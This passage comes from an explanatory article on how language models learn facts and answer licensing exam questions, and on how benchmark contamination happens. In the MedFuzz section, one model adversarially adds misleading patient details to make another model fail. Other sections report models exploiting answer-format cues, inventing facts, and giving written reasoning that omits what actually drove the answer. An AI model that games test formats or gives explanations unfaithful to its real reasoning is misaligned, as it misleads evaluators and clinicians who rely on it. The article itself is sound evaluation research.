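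To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read facts off the model's internal state at different points in a biography. In the model that had seen one version, a classifier could identify the employer only 2% of the time until just before the employer's name appeared. The model had tied the employer to all the preceding text, including the person's birth date and university. A question supplies only the person's name, so most of the text the model needs to produce the answer is missing. In the model that had seen five shuffled versions, classifiers could recover almost every fact before the biography had stated any of them.

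When they mixed questions and answers about half the people into pretraining itself, the model answered questions about the other half with 86.6% accuracy, even though it had seen only one biography of each person. They compare this to studying to pass the test. The result may be relevant to exams because question banks put thousands of exam facts into question-and-answer form. Whether the banks' own questions appear in training data is a separate matter.

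The invented biographies are much simpler than medicine or law, and Chang and colleagues had found that paraphrasing made factual learning slightly worse. To address both problems, Lee and colleagues used 36 real documents that their models had never seen: 12 computer science papers, 12 opinions from US federal appeals courts and 12 medical case reports. They generated a textbook chapter, a blog post and a forum-style question and answer from each document. They then continued training existing models on different mixtures, keeping the total amount of relevant text the same.

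The table gives the results for a 7-billion-parameter model in the version of the experiment closest to real pretraining. A document states the answers to factual questions outright, while inference questions require combining facts.

| Text used in training | Factual questions | Inference questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Original and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
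| Original, paraphrases and the new versions | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| New versions only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

Repeating or paraphrasing the original text barely improved scores on inference questions, while explaining the same content in other forms raised them by about eight or nine points, even though the new versions contained the exact answers less often than the originals did. The gains are modest. With only 322 inference questions, the gap between the second and last rows is 28 questions. But adding the new versions also helped five other models on most measures. The smallest model tested, with 1 billion parameters, gained little.

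Lee and colleagues also explain the earlier disagreement. Paraphrases helped when the model processed a small amount of text before each adjustment of its parameters, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. The benefit disappeared with a large amount, as in Chang's experiments and most commercial pretraining. So a large model needs the same fact in explanations that differ in purpose and setting, not only in wording. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports a similar result. Training on one repeated sentence left a large accuracy gap when a model had to use the fact, and training on restatements, question–answer pairs and implications narrowed it to three or four points.

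For decades, textbooks, review books, flash cards and question banks for exam preparation have used the same facts in different ways. The leading AI companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders cannot count how many versions of each fact a model was trained on.

### The MedQA textbooks

*What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020), which introduced MedQA, shows that the text is of little use without this learning. Jin, Pan and colleagues collected 12,723 English questions from three preparation sites for the American exam (Medbullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio), 34,251 from a preparation site for the exam in mainland China, and 14,123 from the Taiwanese government's archive of past papers. They deleted one wrong option at random from each American and mainland question, leaving four.

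They also supplied the textbooks. For the American exam, they scanned 18 that students widely use, including *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*, and for the mainland Chinese exam, they scanned the 33 official ones. Students in Taiwan use the same books as American students, so the English set was also used for the Taiwanese questions. Two doctors checked 100 questions from each exam and judged that the books contained enough information to answer 88% of the American questions and 100% of the mainland ones.

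Jin and colleagues considered their 18 English textbooks, which contain 12.7 million tokens, far too small a collection to train a language model on, so they built systems that searched the books. Dolma, an open pretraining collection that Jia and colleagues searched, has 2.3 trillion tokens, about 180,000 times as many.

Each system used a search engine to rank the textbook paragraphs by how well their words matched the question and an answer option. A small language model, fine-tuned on the training questions, then used the top paragraphs to score each option. The best system got 36.7% of the American questions right, where guessing would give 25%. The best result on the questions from mainland China was 70.1%.

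| | United States | Mainland China | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that describe a patient case | 98% | 25% | 31% |
| Answerable from the textbooks | 88% | 100% | 87% |
| Full evidence in the top 25 paragraphs | 24% | 75% | 60% |
| Full or partial evidence in the top 5 paragraphs | 10% | 89% | 55% |
| Accuracy of the authors' best search method alone | 36.1% | 37.8% | 34.8% |
| Accuracy of the best system | 36.7% | 70.1% | 42.0% |

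Every row except the last two rests on samples of about 100 questions, and the top-5 row multiplies two of the paper's percentages.

The main difference is in the questions. Three quarters of the mainland ones test a single piece of knowledge, such as which symptom belongs to schizophrenia, and a search for those words will probably find the page. Nearly all the American ones describe a patient without naming the disease. In one example, a mother with poorly controlled diabetes gives birth to a baby who becomes jittery and then has what looks like a seizure. The answer is that the insulin-producing cells in the baby's pancreas have multiplied in response to the mother's high blood sugar. The search engine matched the many words about the mother and returned passages on managing diabetes in pregnancy. It found nothing on the baby because the question doesn't name the condition linking the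 mother's diabetes to the baby's symptoms.

This was made worse because the language model could take in only 512 tokens at a time, including the question. An average American question left room for about seven average paragraphs, and the useful one, if the search had found it at all, often ranked lower than that.

Jin and colleagues concluded that poor searching was the main cause of the low American score. The Taiwanese results suggest that there were other causes, because the search found full evidence for 60% of the questions, yet the best system got only 42.0% right. The mainland system had trained on 27,400 questions, more than twice as many as either of the others, and may have learned some medicine from them. The Taiwanese questions had also been machine-translated, though Jin and colleagues thought that this did little harm.

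Systems that searched textbooks had access to nearly all the necessary text and still scored close to chance on American questions. A search engine can match only the words in the question, while a model that has learned the link between maternal diabetes and low blood sugar in newborns can use that link even when the question doesn't state it. Leading models now answer nearly all MedQA questions correctly without searching textbooks, although some of that accuracy may come from questions that were in their training data.

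### What medical models reproduce word for word

A model can also memorize text verbatim. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine Prevalence Characteristics and Implications*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 50 tokens of a passage from their medical training text and checked whether the continuation contained 30 consecutive tokens of the original. Their main example, Meditron-7B, is a version of Meta's Llama 2 with further training on medical text. Its continuations met this test for 10.48% of passages from clinical guidelines, compared with 1.23% for Llama 2 itself. A version of Meditron with ten times as many parameters reached 21.78%. The rates for research papers were far lower, at 0.25% for full articles.

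Those figures reveal little about medical knowledge unless someone reads the output. Li and colleagues read 800 longer matches and found 118 passages about drugs, such as instructions and side effects, 39 about caring for patients and 28 about biomedical concepts such as genes. They also found 192 copies of a disclaimer from the website WikiDoc, stating that its pages are for education and not for delivering healthcare. The disclaimer made up nearly half of the 400 sampled matches that came from the guidelines. A model should memorise text best when it is repeated word for word on many pages, but memorising this disclaimer doesn't help in an exam.

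Li and colleagues divide memorisation into three types: beneficial (accurate recall of medical facts), uninformative (recall of boilerplate) and harmful (which includes recall of private details from patient records). Much of what Meditron had memorised survived later training on exam questions. For the guidelines, the overlap between what it reproduced before and after that training was 62% to 87%, depending on the length of the opening passage it was given.

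The study also has a result similar to Allen-Zhu and Li's. Meditron-7B scored only 27.02% on MedQA's test questions after training on all its guideline text, and 47.13% after further training on MedQA's separate set of practice questions. Part of the gain probably came from learning the answer format, but being able to recite guidelines was clearly not enough to answer questions about patients.

### Where the account predicts weak results

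If repetition and varied explanation make a fact usable, models should do worst on knowledge that few people write about. Results on rare diseases fit this prediction. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which open models missed about 60% of rare diseases even when the prompt listed the patient's findings. *Fact or Guesswork?* (2025) likewise traced many errors on single medical facts to uncommon terms. However, one of its examples is asterixis, a flapping of the hands that medical students learn as a sign of liver failure, so rarity in print doesn't fully explain the errors.

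Local law is hard to learn because it is rare in training text and each state has its own version of nearly the same rule. Hariri and Ho (2025), in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, turned a US Department of Labor survey of unemployment insurance law into 3,700 questions covering the 50 states and some other jurisdictions. Even with a search tool that supplied passages from state codes, the best of five models got 68% right. For example, Colorado and the federal government both count someone as an employer if they had a worker on 20 days, each in a different week, but Google's Gemini wrongly gave Colorado's threshold as 20 days and the federal one as 20 weeks.

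The five models were mostly small or older ones, such as GPT-4o mini, so current models would probably do better. A follow-up, *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026), found that the official survey used as the answer key had omitted a meaningful number of valid provisions. It also tested a search tool built around the structure of statutes, which scored 83% and beat the commercial products Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI. The multiple-choice section of the bar exam mostly avoids this difficulty, because every participating state tests the same general rules. India's tax papers do present it, and GPT-4o scored about 20% on them.

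The evidence is mixed on whether exams in other languages are another weak spot. Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2026), in *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, gave four leading models of 2025 the Japanese medical licensing exams of 2019 and 2025. Overall scores ranged from 95.6% to 97.2%. None of the models did significantly worse on the 2025 exam, which the government published after their training data ended. A new exam mostly tests established knowledge, and Japanese medicine has plenty of its own textbooks and preparation material. *Performance of Large Language Models on the Brazilian National Medical Education Examination* describes earlier results on other Brazilian exams as inconsistent and suggests that language and local clinical practice both contribute.

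Small models do show a gap between languages. In *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English-Swedish Medical Question Answering* (2026), a model with 1.2 billion parameters scored 13.8 points lower on medical questions in Swedish than in English. Training it on worked reasoning in Swedish cut the gap to less than one point, while the same kind of training in English widened it to 19. This suggests that the model already had much of the knowledge but could not retrieve it when asked in Swedish, though the Swedish material may also have taught it some medicine.

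Models should also learn recent knowledge less well, but for a different reason. When a guideline changes, older documents with the previous advice stay in the collection and outnumber the new ones for years. A new finding also starts with a single paper, before anyone has written the textbook chapters and forum answers that Lee and colleagues found so useful. In the extreme case, the collection has no text on the subject at all. One widely used web collection dates from before the pandemic and contains no mention of COVID.

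Much of what professionals know never reaches the public web. Jia and colleagues found the abbreviation "AVSS", for "afebrile, vital signs stable", 10,766 times in one hospital's discharge notes, but estimated that only 12 documents in Dolma used it in that sense. Of the models they tested on it, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet got it right, and that model got 96% of such terms right overall. A strong model can apparently learn from a handful of documents, but doctors also learn much on the ward that nobody has written down.

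## How a model turns an exam question into an answer

The exam question about the woman with the torn heart muscle doesn't name the muscle, the valve or the condition. A model may have learned which artery supplies the muscle, but it still has to connect her breathlessness and murmur to that fact, and that fact to answer D. Some ways of doing this require much less medical knowledge than others.

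### From the murmur to the artery

A language model converts each token of the question into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, a mechanism called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The feed-forward part of the layer then adds information the model has learned to associate with the result. Researchers think much of a model's factual knowledge is stored in these feed-forward parts. If a question describes a holosystolic murmur at the apex that radiates to the axilla, then by the last layer the numbers for "axilla" also reflect the earlier words in that description. Textbooks use those words together to describe a leaking mitral valve.

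The rest of the case narrows down the cause. Infection and wear can also make a mitral valve leak, but a sudden leak four days after a heart attack, with low blood pressure, is the usual description of a torn papillary muscle. Because the question in the final sentence is about an artery, the most relevant thing the model has learned about papillary muscles is their blood supply.

Researchers at Anthropic observed a step like this in 2025 in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They described to the model a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache, pain below the ribs and abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom to check for. They found activity inside the model representing pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, although neither the question nor the answer mentioned it. When they suppressed that activity, the model suggested a symptom that fitted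 a gallbladder or bile duct problem instead. So a model can infer a diagnosis without writing it down, though one traced case doesn't show how often models answer exam questions this way.

The answer options affect the result too. If the model has to answer at once, it gives each letter a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

P(option i) = e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)

Suppose the scores are 0.5 for the acute marginal artery, 2 for the left anterior descending, 1.5 for the left circumflex and 4 for the posterior descending. The posterior descending, which is the right answer, then gets a probability of 80%, and the left anterior descending comes second with 11%. Only the gaps between the scores matter, so a weak association with the right answer can be enough if the other three are weaker still. GPT-3.5 seems to have worked like this on the bar exam, where it could often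 rule out two options but then picked the wrong one of the remaining pair. Relying on comparisons between the options also helps to explain why accuracy falls when researchers withhold them.

A model that writes out its reasoning can work in stages. It might first write that the murmur suggests mitral regurgitation, then that a papillary muscle has probably torn. The model predicts each new word from the text so far, including what it has just written, so it can work out the artery from the torn papillary muscle instead of making the whole inference in one pass. It can also rule out options one at a time.

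### Four routes to the right letter

Grading the answer records only that the model chose D. The model may have remembered this question, or a close copy, and its answer from the training data. If so, it can produce "posterior descending" without using the patient's symptoms much.

The model may instead have recalled that papillary muscle rupture is associated with the posterior descending artery, which is all it needs once it recognises the condition. A model that lacks this association could still reach the answer by working out which of the two papillary muscles is more vulnerable and which artery supplies it.

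The model could also exploit the format, using features of the options that have nothing to do with the heart, such as their length.

A single answer can combine these routes. Recognising the murmur is recall even when the rest is reasoning, and once reasoning has narrowed the options to two plausible arteries, a half-remembered question may determine which one the model picks. A student's answer can have the same mixed origins, though examiners want it to come from recall and reasoning.

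Researchers try to tell which route a model used by changing the question so that one route no longer works. For example, a model can't recall facts about an invented subject, and a model that looks for familiar words fails when the right option is removed. But most changes affect two routes at once, and some make the question harder for anyone.

### What reasoning training changed

Before late 2024, people mostly got models to reason in writing by asking them to "think step by step", a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. The model then imitated the explanations in its training text. Its developers had usually done little to train it toward steps that led to a correct answer.

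OpenAI's o1, which the company previewed in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, made such training common. DeepSeek published its method. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, a program checks each final answer, and the training procedure makes the successful solutions more likely. DeepSeek scores each attempt against the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

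Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The procedure raises the probability of the tokens in the two right attempts and lowers the probability of the tokens in the others. If all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Over many problems, the model learns to write longer solutions in which it checks earlier steps and abandons approaches that fail.

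DeepSeek did this mainly with problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic. Multiple-choice exam questions also suit the method, because a program can check a letter against a key. But a program that checks only the letter gives a lucky guess as much credit as a sound argument, and with four options a random guess is right a quarter of the time. Training on such questions could therefore strengthen both reasoning and tricks that exploit the question format.

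*The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios* (2026) describes reasoning models as a shift from text prediction to structured inference. That overstates the difference in mechanism, since a reasoning model still produces one token at a time. The change is that developers selected for text that ends in the right answer, which matters a good deal in an exam. In *Medical reasoning in LLMs* (2025), R1 answered 93 of 100 MedQA questions correctly, but a score like that can't show how the model reached its answers.

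### Questions about an organ that does not exist

*Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues, 2025) uses exam questions about an invented subject, so that no test-taker could know it. A doctor on the project wrote a short description of an imaginary organ, the Glianorex, with its own hormones, diseases and diagnostic tests. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded the description into a textbook of about 35,000 words, then wrote four-option questions from it in the style of the USMLE. The models produced 488 questions in English and translated them into French.

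The researchers then gave the questions, without the textbooks, to a range of models. They also gave 100 of the English questions to two doctors who had taken at least one part of the USMLE in the previous five years. Later they tested DeepSeek-V3 in more detail. In one version of the test, they deleted the question and showed the model only the four options.

| Who answered | What they were given | Correct |
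|---|---|---|
| Two doctors | 100 full questions | 27% each |
| All models in the main test, average | Full questions | 63.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Full questions | 70.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | Full questions | 70.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Options only | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | Options only | 45.5% |

The doctors did no better than chance, which is 25%. DeepSeek-V3 scored about 21 points above chance when shown only the options, so their wording must have contained clues to the answer. The model didn't simply favour long answers, because the options it chose did not differ significantly in length from the rest. Restoring the question raised its score by another 24 points.

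Some of the model's written reasoning relied on test-taking strategies. In one case it argued that highly specific answers are often correct when the other choices are generic, and in another that option D looked the most "constructed". Elsewhere it applied the usual features of real autoimmune diseases to the invented ones, which sometimes led to the right answer. It also made up facts, claiming for instance that an imaginary scan was the most specific test for an imaginary inflammation. Step-by-step reasoning barely changed the score, as might be expected when the facts it would need do not exist.

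The experiment also included Meerkat-7B, a small model that had been trained further on multiple-choice medical questions. It outscored its parent model on the English Glianorex questions but not on the French ones. Its medical training could not have taught it about the Glianorex, which is fictional, so it had probably improved at the multiple-choice format. But Griot and colleagues note that a language model generated some of Meerkat's practice questions from textbooks, so it may have learned the patterns of machine-written questions.

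The benchmark's main weakness is that a language model wrote the wrong answers as well as the correct one, and it may have written the wrong ones in a regular way that other models can detect. The researchers used two different models to write the questions and shuffled the options, and models from other companies also scored well, so any such cues were not specific to one model. They could still be common to most machine-written text. The two doctors who reviewed the questions rated them nearly perfect, at 6.94 and 6.86 out of 7, so expert review evidently doesn't catch whatever the models were using.

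Part of a model's above-chance score can also come from real medical knowledge. If a question describes an inflamed organ and one option is an anti-inflammatory drug, choosing it is a sensible inference. The doctors could have made the same inference, but they reported that they mostly guessed because so many questions depended on invented terms. With 100 questions, each of their scores also has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so their true ability could have been somewhat better than chance.

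A rough calculation shows how much these results could matter for a real exam. Let k be the share of questions that a model can answer from what it has learned, and suppose that on all the others it does as well as the average model did on the Glianorex, 64%. Its score is then

k + 0.64 × (1 − k)

On this assumption, a model with a score of 90% could answer only 72% of the questions from what it had learned. If it guessed blindly on the others, the figure would be 87%. Format cues could therefore have inflated the scores of models from 2023 or 2024 considerably. At a score of 99%, which leading models now reach on MedQA, k is still 97% even on the harsher assumption. The format can't account for scores that high, although k includes any questions the model has memorized.

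The harsher assumption probably goes too far, since the people who write and edit real licensing questions try to remove such cues. In 2020, Jin and colleagues trained a small model on thousands of MedQA questions. It could have learned such cues from them, but it still scored not far above chance. Current models are much better at detecting patterns, so they may find cues that it missed.

### Removing the correct answer

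In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice. They argued that the medicine had not changed, so a model that reasoned its way to the original answer should notice that it was missing and choose the replacement.

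All six models in the test did worse, even though the researchers had told them all to reason step by step. DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 correct answers to 57, and OpenAI's o3-mini from 65 to 54. The other four models had no reasoning training. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 55 to 29, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash each got 18 to 25 fewer questions right.

The formula for option scores suggests how this can happen. If we replace "Posterior descending" with "None of the other answers" in the papillary muscle item, and give the new option a score of 1 because it has no particular connection with the case, the probability of the left anterior descending artery rises from 11% to 46%. The new option gets 17%. The scores of the three remaining arteries haven't changed, but the highest-scoring option is now wrong. To get the altered item right, the model has to work out the correct artery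 first, and then infer from its absence that "None of the other answers" is correct.

Bedi and colleagues read the losses as a sign of pattern matching, but the altered questions also require a new judgment. Candidates used to "one best answer" items learn to choose the closest option. When "None of the other answers" is available, they must also decide whether the closest option is close enough. In the papillary muscle item, a cardiologist could object that the posterior descending artery comes from the left circumflex in a minority of people, which makes option C defensible once D is removed. Such ambiguities may be why only 68 of the 100 questions passed the clinician's check.

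The study also did not compare the models with people. Students who have practised on thousands of ordinary questions might well lose points on these questions too, and without their scores it is hard to tell how much of the loss is specific to models. Because the set had only 68 questions, the 95% confidence interval for R1's loss is wide, from about 3 to 19 percentage points.

The differences between the models are more informative than the average loss, because the added difficulty was the same for all six. The two with reasoning training lost 6 and 11 questions, while the others lost 18 to 26. All six wrote out their steps, so doing that was not enough to prevent the larger losses. Reasoning training is the most likely explanation for the gap, though the models also differ in size and training data. R1 still got 84% of the altered questions right, which would be very hard to do just by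 recognising familiar answers, because those had been removed.

### Adding misleading details about the patient

Another way to test a model is to change the case and leave the options alone. In *MedFuzz* (Ness, Matton and colleagues, 2024), one language model tried to mislead another. The attacker, GPT-4, was given a MedQA question and its right answer. It added details about the patient's background that might tempt someone with a prejudice or misconception to choose a wrong option, but was told to leave the right answer obvious to a knowledgeable doctor. If the target still answered correctly, the attacker tried again, up to five times, using the target's reasoning and stated confidence in each option.

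In one example, the original question describes a six-year-old boy with jaundice, anaemia, severe bone pain and elongated, curved blood cells. He has sickle cell disease, and GPT-3.5 answered correctly. The attacker then added that his parents were poor immigrants who believed in herbal remedies and came from a region where haemoglobin C, another inherited blood condition, is more common. It also added a sibling with alpha-thalassemia, a third such condition. GPT-3.5 changed its answer to haemoglobin C.

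The tested models' accuracy fell, but by less with each further attempt. After five attempts, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were still comparable with the human average of 76.6%. A model that had only memorised MedQA cases word for word would probably have scored poorly on so many rewritten ones, so this result is some evidence that the models did more than recall memorised text.

The size of the fall is hard to interpret, because the attacker searched for failures and stopped when it found one, and because models' answers vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 95% of the time, whatever details the attacker adds. Its chance of answering correctly five times in a row is 0.95⁵, or 77%, so the added details would appear to cause an error in almost a quarter of cases even though they had no effect.

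Ness and colleagues tested whether chance could explain some of the successful attacks. For each of a few striking cases, they generated 30 control versions that kept the sentence structure of the attacker's additions but swapped in other details. They then counted how many controls changed the model's probability of answering correctly as much as the real attack had. For the boy with sickle cell disease, none did. For the other cases they report, the share ranged from 10% to 63%, so those attacks may have succeeded by chance.

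Even the sickle cell case is open to dispute. A family's origins and a sibling's condition are evidence that a doctor should consider when diagnosing an inherited disease, though they don't outweigh the curved cells. The control version that the paper quotes includes a detail that favours the right answer. It places the parents in a region where malaria is more common, and the sickle cell gene is most common in such regions.

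The experiment produced firmer evidence about written explanations. When an attack changed the answer of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, the explanation left out at least one of the added details in most cases, and all of them in roughly 10% to 20% of cases. Where it left out all of them, a reader would have seen a medical argument for the wrong diagnosis with no sign of what had prompted it. A model's written reasoning, including the reasoning about the Glianorex, may therefore not show how the model reached its answer.

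Smaller changes can also lower scores. Griot and colleagues cite an experiment in which replacing drug names with their generic or brand-name equivalents lowered performance by up to 10%. Unlike adding "None of the other answers" as an option, this change doesn't make a question harder for someone who knows both names. The most natural explanation is that the model had learned some facts more firmly under one name than under the other, which is a failure of recall.

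*Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (2026) applied the adversarial approach first to MedQA questions and then to 192 open-ended health cases, each with a list of things that a good response should do or avoid. An automated attacker picked a requirement that the model had met and rewrote the case to try to make the model fail it, for example by adding a distracting story or a physiologically impossible finding. The paper reports a lack of robustness in every model tested. Like *MedFuzz*, it shows that a deliberate search can find failures, but it doesn't measure how often models fail on ordinary questions. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (2026), a review of such tests, raises the related objection that the cases researchers use often differ from routine clinical records in structure and completeness.

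### Missing images and newer models

*Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications* (*Nature Medicine*, June 2026) extended this kind of stress test to questions with pictures by removing the images and changing other inputs. As in the early ChatGPT study by Yaneva and colleagues, a correct answer without the picture is ambiguous, because the text may settle the diagnosis, the options may reveal it, or the model may remember the question. A wrong answer is easier to interpret, because the model may have needed the picture.

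Critics of the *Nature Medicine* study objected that its models were already out of date. The same is true of most of these experiments. The newest models in the Glianorex and "None of the other answers" tests date from early 2025, and those in *MedFuzz* from mid-2024. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, performed best on the open-ended cases in the 2026 adversarial study before any attack. The results are evidence about how those models reached their scores, but only weak evidence about current models, especially since the scores of models with reasoning training had already fallen much less than the rest when the right option was removed.

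Researchers would also learn less from repeating the tests on MedQA than they once would have. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* (2026) points out that the benchmark hardly distinguishes between leading models when they all score close to the maximum. In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026) responded by building a benchmark with questions that researchers can regenerate. They wanted to measure complex medical reasoning, at which they consider models weaker than at answering multiple-choice questions from specialist exams.

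Models from late 2025 were still weak at drawing up a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Arya Rao and colleagues at Harvard and elsewhere tested 21 models on 29 standard patient cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, according to *LLMs fall short on clinical reasoning tasks*. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that the models were highly accurate at naming the final diagnosis but did worse at the differential. A multiple-choice exam supplies most of that list in the answer options. Human candidates benefit from this too, and the good ones use the options to check their reasoning or to notice a possibility they had overlooked.

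## How exam questions get into training data and benchmarks

A model can memorize an exam question only if its training data contained that question or something close to it. Developers collect training text from websites, books and datasets, and exam questions appear in all three. Researchers who build benchmarks look for questions in the same places, so a benchmark often consists of questions that could already be in a model's training data.

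### How questions spread

Examiners release some questions themselves. The USMLE programme posts sample items, and the Taiwanese government keeps an archive of past papers. *GPT-4 passes most of the 297 written Polish Board Certification Examinations* (2024) describes how a Polish doctors' organisation put specialist exams online in April 2023. The organisation stored each answer key in a separate file that listed only question numbers and letters. A model trained only on the question files would have learned how the questions were worded but not which options were correct.

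Question banks put the question, the right answer and an explanation on one page, which is the most useful form for training a model. Many charge for access, but programs that collect training text can reach their free samples and the flash cards students share.

Candidates also write down the questions they remember. The Polish study raises the possibility that doctors had discussed particular questions online before the official release. In India, the practice is common enough that examiners try to stop it. In September 2026, the board that runs NEET-PG, the entrance exam for postgraduate medical training, warned candidates and coaching institutes not to compile or circulate questions from memory, according to Hindustan Times' *NEET PG Exam 2026* (2026). Few people remember a question word for word, so most questions shared this way are reworded, and some have the wrong answer.

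Finally, researchers copy each other's datasets. MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical exam questions, has an open licence, so anyone can reuse it. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) converted 6,150 of its questions to a new format and kept the experts' explanations. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, also includes MedMCQA. Each conversion can add another public copy with slightly different text.

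Copies of test questions can also end up in training data that developers have tried to clean. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the data used to train Olmo 3, which its developers publish. They found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, in the data for one of the later training stages. Olmo's developers had filtered the data to remove benchmark questions and were reporting ZebraLogic scores at the time. They have since fixed the error. Outsiders could not have found this error in a model with secret training data.

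### Three benchmarks and their sources

*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) compiles 193,155 questions for two Indian exams, AIIMS PG and NEET PG. Both select medical graduates for specialist training, so neither is strictly a licensing exam, but they test similar knowledge. The 182,822 training questions come from mock tests and online test series on open websites and in books. The 6,150 test questions come from past AIIMS papers, and another 4,183 from NEET PG form the development set, which is used to tune a system before the final test. Each record holds the question, four options, the right answer and an explanation. The compilers removed questions that needed an image or contained certain words, including "India". The word filter probably removed some questions on local law and public health, which models tend to answer less accurately.

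CMExam's questions come from China's medical licensing exam. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on CMExam* (2023) reports that the compilers gathered 96,161 past questions from the internet and kept 68,119 after removing duplicates and questions that relied on pictures or tables. The exam doesn't include explanations, so the compilers took them from commercial preparation sites and matched them to 85% of the questions.

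*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a benchmark of 15,908 questions in 57 subjects. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources. The Professional Medicine part consists of USMLE practice questions, and the Professional Law part draws on the bar exam.

The supply of bar exam questions was small. Hendrycks and colleagues put the number of available multistate bar questions at under 5,000. Their law test has about 1,500 questions, and they collected roughly 2,000 more for a training experiment. If all of these were bar questions, the team had gathered at least 70% of the public supply. Anyone else collecting bar questions for a benchmark or training would have ended up with many of the same ones.

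According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI tested GPT-4 on similar material, using either the latest publicly available official past papers or practice exams from study books it had bought. For the Uniform Bar Exam, collaborators at the legal technology company Casetext and Stanford's CodeX centre ran the test instead.

Compiling a benchmark can also make contamination worse. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that most of the questions in their benchmark, MMLU, came from websites or PDFs with the answers on separate pages, which made it less likely that a model had learned the two together. MMLU then put each question and its answer in one record. The researchers published a list of their sources to help developers avoid the questions, but other people have copied and discussed MMLU in the six years since.

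Hendrycks and colleagues also checked whether GPT-3 had memorised the questions. If it had, it should have scored best on the subjects whose questions were most predictable to it. Instead, predictability and accuracy had a correlation of −0.43 across subjects. That is good evidence against wholesale memorisation by GPT-3. But the comparison uses averages for whole subjects, so a few memorised questions in each would not show up, and it does not test models trained on later copies of the web.

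How compilers divide a benchmark into training and test questions also matters, because an exam may repeat similar questions from one sitting to the next. Pal and colleagues noticed this repetition, so they kept real exams out of the training part. They also dropped test and development questions that were nearly identical to another question. CMExam's compilers instead assigned questions at random, with 80% going to training. If a test question has one reworded version in the collection, there is an 80% chance that the version is in the training part. If it has two, the chance that at least one is there is 96%. Small models trained on CMExam came close to GPT-3.5 on its test questions, and these reworded versions could explain part of their success.

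### From the exact question to the style of the exam

Contamination comes in degrees. The question about the woman with the torn heart muscle, whose answer was the posterior descending artery, can illustrate them.

| What the training data contains | Example | What the model could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| The exact question and its answer | The same case and four arteries, with D as the answer | The answer to this question |
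| A reworded question | A 59-year-old man with the same murmur three days after a heart attack | The whole chain from symptoms to artery |
| A different question on the same fact | "Which artery supplies the posteromedial papillary muscle?" | The last link in the chain |
| Only the exam's style | Cases about other organs, with four or five options | How such questions work |

An exact copy of a question helps a model much less without the answer than with it, as with the Polish exams. A reworded copy can be nearly as useful as the original, because the details that changed, such as ages and pulse rates, don't affect the answer. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists what can remain after developers delete every exact copy: paraphrases, fragments of solutions, records of discussions and synthetic data (text that another model wrote). Any of these could lead a model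 to the right answer.

The last two rows of the table are hard to call cheating. Many textbooks state the fact in the third row, and a medical student who had never seen the exam's format would be badly prepared.

### Studying or having seen the test

Exam boards let candidates practise on any number of published questions, but not on questions still in use. In January 2024 the USMLE programme invalidated the scores of a group of candidates with links to Nepal after it took anomalous patterns in their results as a sign that they had seen questions in advance. The candidates could retake the exams to show that they could pass.

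The paper for NEET, the entrance exam for India's medical schools, leaked in 2026. Gokulan reports in *They studied for years, then had to do it all twice* that the authorities ordered a nationwide retest. Millions of candidates sat the exam again under extraordinary security, according to Yusliza (2026) in *Soalan bocor, peperiksaan semula calon doktor dikawal ketat tentera*. Most of them had presumably never seen the leaked paper, but the authorities could not tell who had, so they treated every score as unreliable.

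Both boards treated access to the leaked questions as enough, without trying to measure how much a candidate had learned from them. That rule is hard to apply to a language model, because its developers may have collected a textbook, a legitimate question bank and a forum post with recalled questions together.

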